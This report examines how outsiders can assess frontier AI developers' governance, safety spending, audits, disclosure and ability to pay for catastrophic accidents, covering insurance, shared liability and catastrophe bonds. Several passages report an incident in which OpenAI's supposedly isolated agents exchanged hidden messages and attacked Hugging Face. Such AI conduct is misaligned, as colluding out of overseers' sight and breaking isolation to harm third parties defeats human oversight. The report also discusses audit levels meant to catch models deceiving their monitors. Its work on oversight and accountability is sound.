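Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty makes it easier to defend an expensive pause if shareholders object. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

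The duty permits safety spending but doesn't require any particular amount. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so someone who owns no shares in Anthropic can't sue if they think it has cut its safety budget too far. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper, since they must not consider shareholders' financial interests at all in safety and security decisions. But OpenAI has not explained which decisions this covers. It should clearly cover cancelling a safety test, though it may not cover giving a product team chips that safety researchers wanted. The nonprofit's directors would enforce the rule, but almost all of them also sit on the company's board, which has to follow it.

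Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive or approve a budget itself. If managers cut safety spending, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to reverse the cut, or replace directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, which currently has two members.

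Financial Express reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company in which each has one vote. Any four founders who agree could therefore decide how to cast all of those votes. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Outside investors cannot force the developer to end a pause, but the public's protection also depends heavily on what a few founders want.

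The founders would bear part of the cost of a pause. Each holds at least 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces each founder's personal loss to about $400 million. The pledge weakens their financial reason to avoid a pause, though they may also care how much their charities receive.

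Control is more concentrated at SpaceX and Meta. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control their respective companies' shareholder votes, so each could fund a large safety programme or end it. None of these arrangements reserves any money for safety work. A company whose board votes for a pause still has to pay its suppliers, and in bankruptcy creditors would have a claim on whatever it had planned to spend on safety.

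### What the scorecards measure

The first broad check on developers' promises covered the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

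A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so a company with good but secret security could score zero. None of the indicators measured spending. One was whether the company advances AI safety research, and a company spending $1 million on that could earn the same point as one spending $1 billion. OpenAI's high score is therefore compatible with the reports that it gave its safety team too little computing power.

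The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and uses expert judgement as well as published documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. On existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster, no company scored above a D+.

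The index has no indicator for spending either. The closest are its indicators for technical safety research and for support of outside researchers. These can show whether a company does the work, but not whether it has the money to continue. A company could halve its safety budget and keep its grade for some time, as long as it went on publishing similar research and policies.

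## Getting evidence that outsiders can rely on

Most of the information behind a developer's coverage ratio or safety grade comes from the developer. To decide how much to trust a figure, an assessor can ask who has checked it and who could act if it were false.

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | Who has checked it | Who could act if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts and interviews | Usually nobody outside the company | Investors, occasionally |
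| Leaked drafts and accounts | Reporters, who may have seen only part of the document | Almost nobody |
| Unaudited figures in a securities filing | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who look for gaps but don't verify the numbers | Investors and the SEC |
| Audited annual accounts | Outside accountants, mostly by testing samples | Investors and the SEC, who can also pursue the accountants |
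| Bank records, contracts and computing logs | The assessor, by direct inspection | Anyone to whom the company vouched for them |

A leak can contain better information than its place in the table suggests. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The loss is consistent with the revenue and costs, which is a quick first check on any leak. The net loss was $60.4 billion, and without the notes to the accounts an outsider can't tell how much of the extra $39.5 billion was cash.

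A genuine leak can also be out of date. In September 2026 Reuters reported from a confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. MarketWatch later added up the contracts described in the public filing and got as much as $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK. Five weeks after the Reuters report, the company's own total was $895.4 billion. The three figures cover different sets of contracts, so all of them could be right, but anyone relying on the leak would have missed more than two-fifths of the commitments.

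Even audited accounts can be false. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, although its accounts had passed audits for years. A lender considering a large loan should therefore confirm the developer's cash balances directly with its banks.

### What a listed developer has to publish

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The announcement did not give the number of shares or a price. Anthropic released the public version on 26 October. Its table of contractual obligations was blank, as it had been in the first confidential draft and five amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November, so investors had 16 days to consider it before the company set its share price.

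When SEC staff review a company's filing, they can ask the company to explain its accounting, support its claims or say more about its risks. They don't certify that the filing is true. The SEC publishes its letters and the company's replies, usually at least 20 business days after the review ends. An assessor should read them to see which figures the staff questioned.

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. It must also report certain events, such as bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack, generally within four business days. The cyberattack rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data, so it may not apply when a developer's agents break into someone else's.

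Disclosure rules require a company to describe major legal proceedings, but they generally let it leave out a claim for damages of up to 10% of its current assets (cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year). Anthropic's liquid assets alone were $131.7 billion on 30 June, so this rule would have let it omit a $13 billion lawsuit, almost nine times the size of the authors' settlement. Lawsuits that raise largely the same issues count together toward the 10%, and accounting rules may require disclosure even below that threshold. For environmental cases brought by a government, the threshold is normally $300,000, and a company can raise it to $1 million at most.

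No SEC rule requires a company to report safety spending as a separate figure, and a company doesn't have to announce every dangerous ability it finds in an unreleased model. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence. They can use it only if what the company left out made one of its statements misleading. For example, if a developer tells investors that it has tested all its models, they may be able to sue over a test it skipped.

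The wording of risk warnings can also matter. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's first warning begins "Our models have in the past behaved" and then lists unintended and misaligned behaviour. This admission about the past is better evidence than a warning about what might happen. Companies have a reason to word these warnings carefully. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had occurred.

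A private developer can keep almost all of this to itself. It may have to file a short notice when it sells shares privately, and it must not defraud its investors, but it does not have to publish its accounts. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as next year, which would require it to publish full accounts.

OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The first was due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) recommends that the report state how much funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the nonprofit's safety committee receives, in numbers that can be compared from year to year. Those numbers would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI funds its safety oversight, but not whether it could pay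 for an accident.

### When a possible loss appears in the accounts

A lawsuit is a loss contingency, meaning a possible loss that depends on future events. Under the US rule, ASC 450, a company records a loss as a liability only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is less than probable but more than remote, the company describes it in a note and either gives an estimate or states that it can't.

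The international rule, IAS 37, is similar but has a lower threshold. It treats a payment as probable if it is more likely than not, while accountants in the United States usually read "probable" as about 70% or more. A company with a 60% chance of losing a case might record a debt under IAS 37 but not under ASC 450.

Music publishers including Universal, Sony and Warner Chappell, for example, have sued Anthropic, alleging that it copied lyrics and compositions to train its models. NDTV Profit reports that the cases are at a preliminary stage and that the publishers haven't specified damages. If one of the suits concerned 10,000 songs, Anthropic could owe between $2 million and $1.5 billion, at $200 to $150,000 per work. The table uses invented figures to follow this suit through later stages.

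| Stage | Debt recorded under ASC 450 | Debt recorded under IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Early: a loss is possible, but nobody can estimate it | $0, with a note | $0, with a note |
| A settlement of $300m to $900m is probable, and no figure in the range is more likely than another | $300m, the lowest figure | $600m, the midpoint |
| The parties agree on $700m | $700m | $700m |

The same lawsuit can therefore appear as $300 million or $600 million, depending on where the company reports. A company also has a reason to delay recording any figure, because the other side's lawyers will read the accounts.

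Once the amount is settled, the accounts can also help to date the payment. The last instalment to the authors was scheduled for September 2027, but Anthropic classed everything it still owed them on 30 June 2026 as a current liability, which normally means a debt due within a year. This supports the earlier inference that Anthropic's fundraising triggered early payment.

A developer does not record a debt for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Both rules require an event that has already created the obligation, so a future accident doesn't count, however likely it is. The 2% chance of a $100 billion accident in the earlier example would add nothing to the developer's recorded debts. Even if the accident happened in January, before the company published its accounts for December, the company would describe it in a note and record the debt in the following year.

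Such a risk is likely to appear only among the risk warnings, like the one about insurers' capacity that National Law Review quotes from Anthropic's filing. A zero in the accounts therefore isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### What a financial audit leaves untested

An auditor gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. An error is material if it could change an investor's decision. For a company with small profits or none, auditors often set the threshold at around 0.5% to 1% of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 0.5% would be about $340 million a year. The company could therefore record $300 million of ordinary product research as safety research without affecting the auditor's opinion.

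The auditor also doesn't check whether a sale was safe. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. On revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. An auditor can confirm that these customers paid, but someone else has to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards should have stopped them.

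A newly listed company's auditor doesn't have to report on internal controls, the procedures that keep false entries out of the accounts, until the company's second annual report. Anthropic's second annual report will come in early 2028.

The going-concern review sounds closer to a test of ability to pay. Under US rules, managers must consider whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due within a year of publishing its accounts. If so, they must disclose the problem. The auditor makes a separate assessment. But the review covers conditions that managers know about or could reasonably know about, not accidents that might happen. One year is also too short for a developer with long contracts. In the earlier projection with halved revenue, Anthropic would still have $94 billion in September 2028 but nothing a year later, so it could pass going-concern reviews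 in both early 2027 and early 2028.

### Safety promises that an auditor could check

Safety auditors need specific commitments to check against the facts, and developers' published frameworks often don't provide them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

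All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what a company has put in writing, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Vague wording is still a serious problem for an outside assessor, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something.

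Companies seem able to make better promises. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median score.

### Four levels of frontier AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for checking safety claims. Independent auditors would use non-public information to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

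The auditors would examine the whole company instead of a single model, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead outsiders about the rest. A company's main chatbot may have strong safeguards while a research model has none. A safe product may also become unsafe when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. And protecting a product does little good if thieves can copy the weights from the training system.

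Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs and dates are their own rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions from outside, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Undisclosed models, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
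| 2, moderate | Several months; some access to model internals, records of how computing is allocated, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, authority to examine anything | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
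| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release rules. At level 3, they could confirm that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 draws on arms control and should satisfy even a government that expects the company to cheat.

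The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments beginning quickly, so an assessor shouldn't treat either level as available before seeing it in use. Several of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems and might gain from more demand for such work, although the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

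OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows why the audit level matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. When the agents' activity crashed a server, OpenAI rebuilt the server and accidentally wiped the message board. Auditors doing a level 1 audit of ChatGPT would have had no reason to look at that board. Level 2 interviews might have identified the staff who noticed the messages, and tamper-evident logs would have preserved the messages.

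These audits help only indirectly with financial questions. Computing allocation records, available from level 2 upward, could show whether a safety team received the share the company promised. But the audits don't cover cash, insurance or debts, so a company could pass at level 4 and still be unable to pay for an accident.

### Written records of safety decisions

Auditors can work faster if the company has already recorded what it decided and why. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) looks to other dangerous industries for a model of how to keep such records. Aviation standards require software makers to keep records throughout the software's life so that inspectors can trace how it was developed. Before the Fukushima accident, by contrast, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts.

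Kierans and colleagues would add six things to the voluntary AI risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency:

- records of how a company actively deals with safety problems, beyond compliance
- guidance on how to avoid overlooking known risks
- defined roles, so that decisions about risk don't become automatic
- templates that show what the organisation has learned
- the reasons for each decision that traded safety against something else
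- a requirement to consult people with different expertise and interests

The reasons for trade-offs would be most useful to an assessor. If managers rejected a $50 million test because it would delay a release, the record would show what the precaution cost and who rejected it. But none of the six items requires a safety budget or a statement of funds.

Voluntary standards can also matter in court. In a 1932 case, a US court found a tugboat's owner negligent for failing to carry a working radio, even though few tugboats had one. A developer that ignores an inexpensive and well-known precaution could face the same argument. Kierans and colleagues think good records reduce the liability of responsible developers, which is plausible if the developer acted on the warnings it recorded. But a company that recorded a danger and released the model anyway would be giving claimants their best evidence,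 so its lawyers may well advise it to write less.

The proposal also suggests limiting certified companies' liability, a bargain like the one in US nuclear law. An assessor would then have to interpret coverage ratios differently. The developer in the earlier example had $20 billion and a possible $100 billion accident. If the law capped its liability at $15 billion, its ratio would rise from 0.2 to 1.33, but the victims would receive $5 billion less.

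### Evaluators inside the company, new laws and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects Anthropic to do this even if its rivals don't.

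Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models months before the public does, which could make them more useful than testers who get two weeks of access before a launch. Their usefulness would depend on whether their contract lets them enter any project, publish without the company's approval and keep their access after a critical finding. They would also need explicit permission to see safety budgets, and would have no obvious reason to examine the company's ability to pay for harm.

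State laws mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues note also covers models in internal use, and therefore some unreleased models. The law doesn't require a safety budget or proof of funds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It also concerns safety plans and serious incidents, not money. However, it places its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and already employs people who can judge whether a company could pay its claims.

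Illinois has gone further with an audit law, SB 315. A required audit is better evidence than a required publication because someone outside the company has to check the document against the facts. An assessor should read each audit report to see whether the auditor examined models in internal use, and whether the auditor tested what the company did or only read its policies. Unless the report also covers budgets and cash, it can't support a conclusion about either.

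Two California bills deal with the people who would do the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, including before release, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have made it harder for victims to win, so it would have reduced what a developer owed without increasing what it could pay. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report misconduct by them. This would make audits more trustworthy but would not require developers to have them.

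The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could in principle examine unreleased models, safety spending and financial strength, so an assessor should ask each company for the auditor's instructions. If the instructions cover only whether internal controls exist, the audit will not provide the evidence needed on any of those three subjects.

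### Checking claims that have to stay secret

A developer may have good reasons not to publish its safety budget or computing logs. Outsiders can still use four methods to check claims about them, though some of these methods are much more mature than others.

Accountants already offer agreed-upon procedures. The client and the people who will rely on the report choose a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. Suppose a developer claims to have spent $1 billion on safety. The steps might be:

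1. Compare the list of safety staff with the payroll.
2. Trace a sample of 100 payments to outside testers from the invoice to the bank statement.
3. Multiply the computing hours used by safety projects by the price in the supply contract.
4. List any cost that the company has divided between safety and other work, with its reason for the division.

The accountant might trace $700 million to full-time safety work and find that the other $300 million paid for engineers who also built products and kept no record of their hours. Readers could then decide how much of the $300 million to count as safety spending. This method is ready to use, but the accountant answers only the questions on the list, so the parties have to define "safety" before the work starts. For example, training a chatbot to be polite might or might not count as safety work.

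Comparing computing logs with suppliers' invoices can test a claim about how a developer uses its chips. The invoices show how many hours the company bought, and the logs should account for all of them:

hours bought = training and research + serving customers + safety work + idle time + unexplained hours

Suppose a developer pays for 5 billion chip-hours in a quarter. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $10 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. The logs record 3 billion hours for training and research, 1.5 billion for customers, 200 million for safety and 250 million idle. Safety therefore received 4% of the hours, and 50 million hours, or 1%, remain unexplained.

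Even 1% of the chip hours is enough to hide large training runs. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours for that. A developer could therefore fit seven such runs into the unexplained hours, but not a run 100 times as large, which would take 700 million hours.

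Auditors routinely check invoices, but they have no routine way to check what a company used its computing hours for. A company could label a training run as customer service. Brundage and colleagues describe accounting for computing use as technically difficult, and they expect auditors to take many claims about it on trust in lower-level audits.

Secure review rooms let an auditor read documents or test models without taking copies away. Companies use similar arrangements in mergers, where a "clean team" studies a rival's secrets but stays out of commercial decisions. The method is well established for contracts, insurance policies and budgets, but less so for models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried protected computing environments that hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

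Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for trust, and the simplest kind already works well. Each night the developer runs its logs through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and sends the auditor the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the logs' contents. If the auditor later asks for a particular day's logs, a different fingerprint would reveal that the developer had altered them after that night. A matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the logs were accurate when written.

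Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that the salaries in a fingerprinted payroll file total more than $500 million, while keeping each salary secret. Such proofs are practical for small calculations like this, but applying them to a whole frontier training run remains a research problem. They also cannot detect invented employees in the payroll file, so an accountant still has to compare the file with the bank statements.

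### Secrecy, cost and who pays the auditor

Developers' worries about leaks are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and each auditor with deep access is another possible source of leaks. But secrecy rarely justifies refusing all access. The testing organisation METR, for example, has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and then told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Under the proposal, auditors would draw a negative conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

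Audit fees are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came to about $7.7 million an hour, so a $1 million audit would cost it about eight minutes' revenue. Delays and staff time would probably cost more than the fee. A small developer, however, might decide not to launch a product because of the cost.

Staffing is likely to be a bigger limit than money. The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If a law suddenly required thorough audits of every developer, companies would probably get quick ones from inexperienced auditors.

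An auditor who depends on the audited company for fees or future access has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered, and measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI company. The results are still good evidence that developers shouldn't choose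 their own auditors.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise about $68 million a year, enough for more than ten audits at $5 million each. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an auditor misses a danger.

### A single report on money and safety

A lender or regulator would find it easier to use one report that covered both finances and safety. Some reports in other fields connect the two. IFRS S1, an international standard for sustainability reporting, requires companies to connect their sustainability risks with their financial statements. US nuclear operators report regularly on the money they have saved for dismantling reactors.

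The outline below is a proposal for AI developers, not an existing standard.

| Line in the report | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Liquid assets of each company in the group, on a stated date | Confirmation from the banks |
| Payments due in each of the next three years, with those the company can cancel shown separately | Contracts |
| Insurance for harm to others, after exclusions and past claims | Full policies |
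| Largest claim the developer could pay in full within a year, in normal conditions and with revenue halved | Recalculation from the lines above |
| Safety spending on staff, computing and outside tests, last year and next year | Agreed-upon procedures; board-approved budget |
| Computing hours bought, hours used for safety, and hours unexplained | Invoices compared with logs |
| Models in training or internal use, with the date and level of the last audit | Safety auditor's inspection |
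| Each safety pledge, the cost of completing it, and any ring-fenced funds | Board records and trust documents |
| Serious incidents since the last report, with a range for possible claims | Incident logs and legal files |

A company could keep the names of unreleased models and the details of its contracts in a confidential version for regulators, lenders and insurers. The accountant would sign the financial lines, and the safety auditor would sign the lines on models and incidents. They would have to work together on the computing line, because the accountant can trace the invoices but probably can't tell whether the computing was used to train a model or to serve customers. The company should update the report after every serious incident and every large new contract, since either could make last quarter's figures useless.

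## Securing the money in advance

Even if a developer reports its finances accurately, the money could be gone by the time a court orders it to pay. Financial security reduces that risk by setting money aside before an accident or by adding someone else's promise to pay. The table compares five forms that apply, or could apply, to AI developers.

| Method | Who holds the money | Sum it could cover | What an assessor has to check |
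|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, or an insurer that the developers own together | About $2bn per developer; $20bn at the very most | Exclusions, and the insurer's own finances |
| Shared liability | Rival developers, who pay only after an accident | Perhaps hundreds of billions | Whether the accident would weaken the rivals too |
| Catastrophe bonds | A separate company, which keeps investors' money in safe assets | $0.35bn to $0.5bn for the industry at first | What triggers a payment, and who receives it |
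| Government indemnity | The treasury | Whatever the law promises | The limit and conditions in the law |
| Minimum assets | The developer | Whatever the rule requires | Bank balances, and other creditors' rights to them |

### How US nuclear operators cover an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a US nuclear operator can owe the public after an accident and requires the industry to have money ready up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes four layers:

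1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the harm exceeds that, the owners of every reactor in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this layer comes to $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

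The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the first two layers total $15.5 billion. The commission's figure of more than $16 billion evidently includes the third layer.

Most of this is a promise to pay later. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year for any one accident, before the surcharge, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. At that rate, the owners of the 95 reactors would pay about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

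For a $2 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $15.8 million per reactor, all within a year. A $20 billion accident would exhaust all three layers and leave $3.7 billion for Congress to consider. An accident that cost as much as Fukushima, about $190 billion, would leave more than 90% uncovered.

Every year, each owner has to show the regulator how it would pay its share, for instance with a surety bond (a financial company's promise to pay if the owner doesn't), a bank's letter of credit, or government securities held in escrow. A certified financial statement is also acceptable if it shows that the owner could produce the cash within three months. If an owner fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, take a legal claim over all its property, and suspend or revoke its licence.

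The scheme's best-known test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The total cost, including litigation, was about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has required the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay.

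### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and no other company would be liable. A hospital using the model, for example, would not need to insure against the same accident, so insurers would have more capacity to cover the developer. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability.

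Trout answers the objection that a cap lets developers take risks at victims' expense by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap set well above a developer's means costs them little. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. This was a reasonable answer in 2024, but Anthropic could now pay an estimated $228 billion within a year in normal conditions. A $200 billion cap could therefore deprive victims of $28 billion that the company was able to pay. To follow Trout's reasoning now, a lawmaker would need to set a higher cap, or one that rises with developers' assets.

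In his 2025 article, Trout suggests requiring only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, with policies of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

Such a policy isn't for sale today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but that coverage much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. The average owner of a single-reactor nuclear site pays $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy, or about 0.2% of the limit. At 10%, a $2 billion AI policy would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

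To supply the missing insurance, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, in which regulators make insurance companies cover the risk together. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers.

A mutual's capital can be smaller than the combined limits of the policies it sells. Suppose five developers each put in $400 million, and the mutual sells each of them a $2 billion policy. The mutual then holds $2 billion but has promised up to $10 billion. If the same flaw caused a $2 billion accident at two of the developers, the mutual could pay only half of what it owed, unless it had bought reinsurance. An assessor therefore needs to see the mutual's accounts as well as the policy.

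Even a policy that pays in full would cover only 10% of a $20 billion claim and 1% of a $200 billion one. Anthropic's liquid assets after its share sale were more than 100 times the policy limit. The payout would help most if the developer is small or has already spent its cash. For the richest developers, the case for compulsory insurance depends mainly on whether the insurer would prevent accidents.

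### Making rivals pay what the developer can't

Friedman's plan would raise far more by making the other frontier developers pay whatever the one responsible for the harm can't. He models it on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policyholders of a failed competitor.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from such things as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If H is the harm, A is what the responsible developer pays and w is a risk score, developer i owes

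(H − A) × wᵢ ÷ (sum of the other developers' scores)

Suppose an accident costs $200 billion and the developer that caused it can pay $60 billion. The four other developers split the remaining $140 billion in proportion to their risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so they owe $56 billion, $42 billion, $28 billion and $14 billion. If the last one has only $5 billion, victims are still $9 billion short.

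Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely once they share the cost of a rival's accidents. They might agree on outside audits or share tools that keep models under control. He suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

A developer might also take more risks if it expects its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up its own money. He concedes that this could destroy a company about to make an important safety discovery. The law could instead set a lower threshold and treat the rivals' payments as loans the developer must repay. He adds that bankruptcy already lets developers leave part of the cost to victims, whereas rivals would have the knowledge to object.

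Using up the developer's money could also be expensive for its rivals. In the earlier bankruptcy calculation for Anthropic, victims owed $200 billion received only $83 billion because suppliers claimed $400 billion from the same assets. Under Friedman's scheme, the rivals would owe the remaining $117 billion. In effect, they would be paying for Anthropic's computing contracts. A law could prevent this by ranking accident victims ahead of suppliers.

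How much the scheme could raise depends on who belongs to it. Together, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX had at least $475 billion in cash and short-term investments, measured on slightly different dates in 2026. Before paying any other bills, they could cover a $200 billion claim but less than half of a $1 trillion one. An AI catastrophe would also probably hurt all of them at once. If regulators stopped the sale of frontier models, developers would have to pay for a rival's accident while their own income fell. US reactor owners have some protection against this because the law limits each reactor's payment and spreads it over several years.

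### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for extreme AI risks. Investors pay money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. AI developers pay the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the company releases some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

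The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because nobody knows the true figure, investors would want an extra four to six times the assumed loss, bringing the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would pay the coupon on a bond of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

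A $500 million bond with a 10% coupon might cover losses above $1 billion. In symbols, if X is the loss from the accident, T the level at which payment starts and K the money in the bond, the payment is

min(X − T, K)

or nothing if X is below T. An accident that costs $1.3 billion would release $300 million, and the investors would get back $200 million. If this happened after four quiet years, they would have earned $200 million in coupons and lost $300 million. An accident costing $20 billion would release the whole $500 million, or 2.5% of the loss.

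The trigger determines how quickly victims get paid and how many disputes arise. A trigger based on court awards is accurate but slow. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power without permission, is faster but may miss a catastrophe. The proposal is to combine them, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

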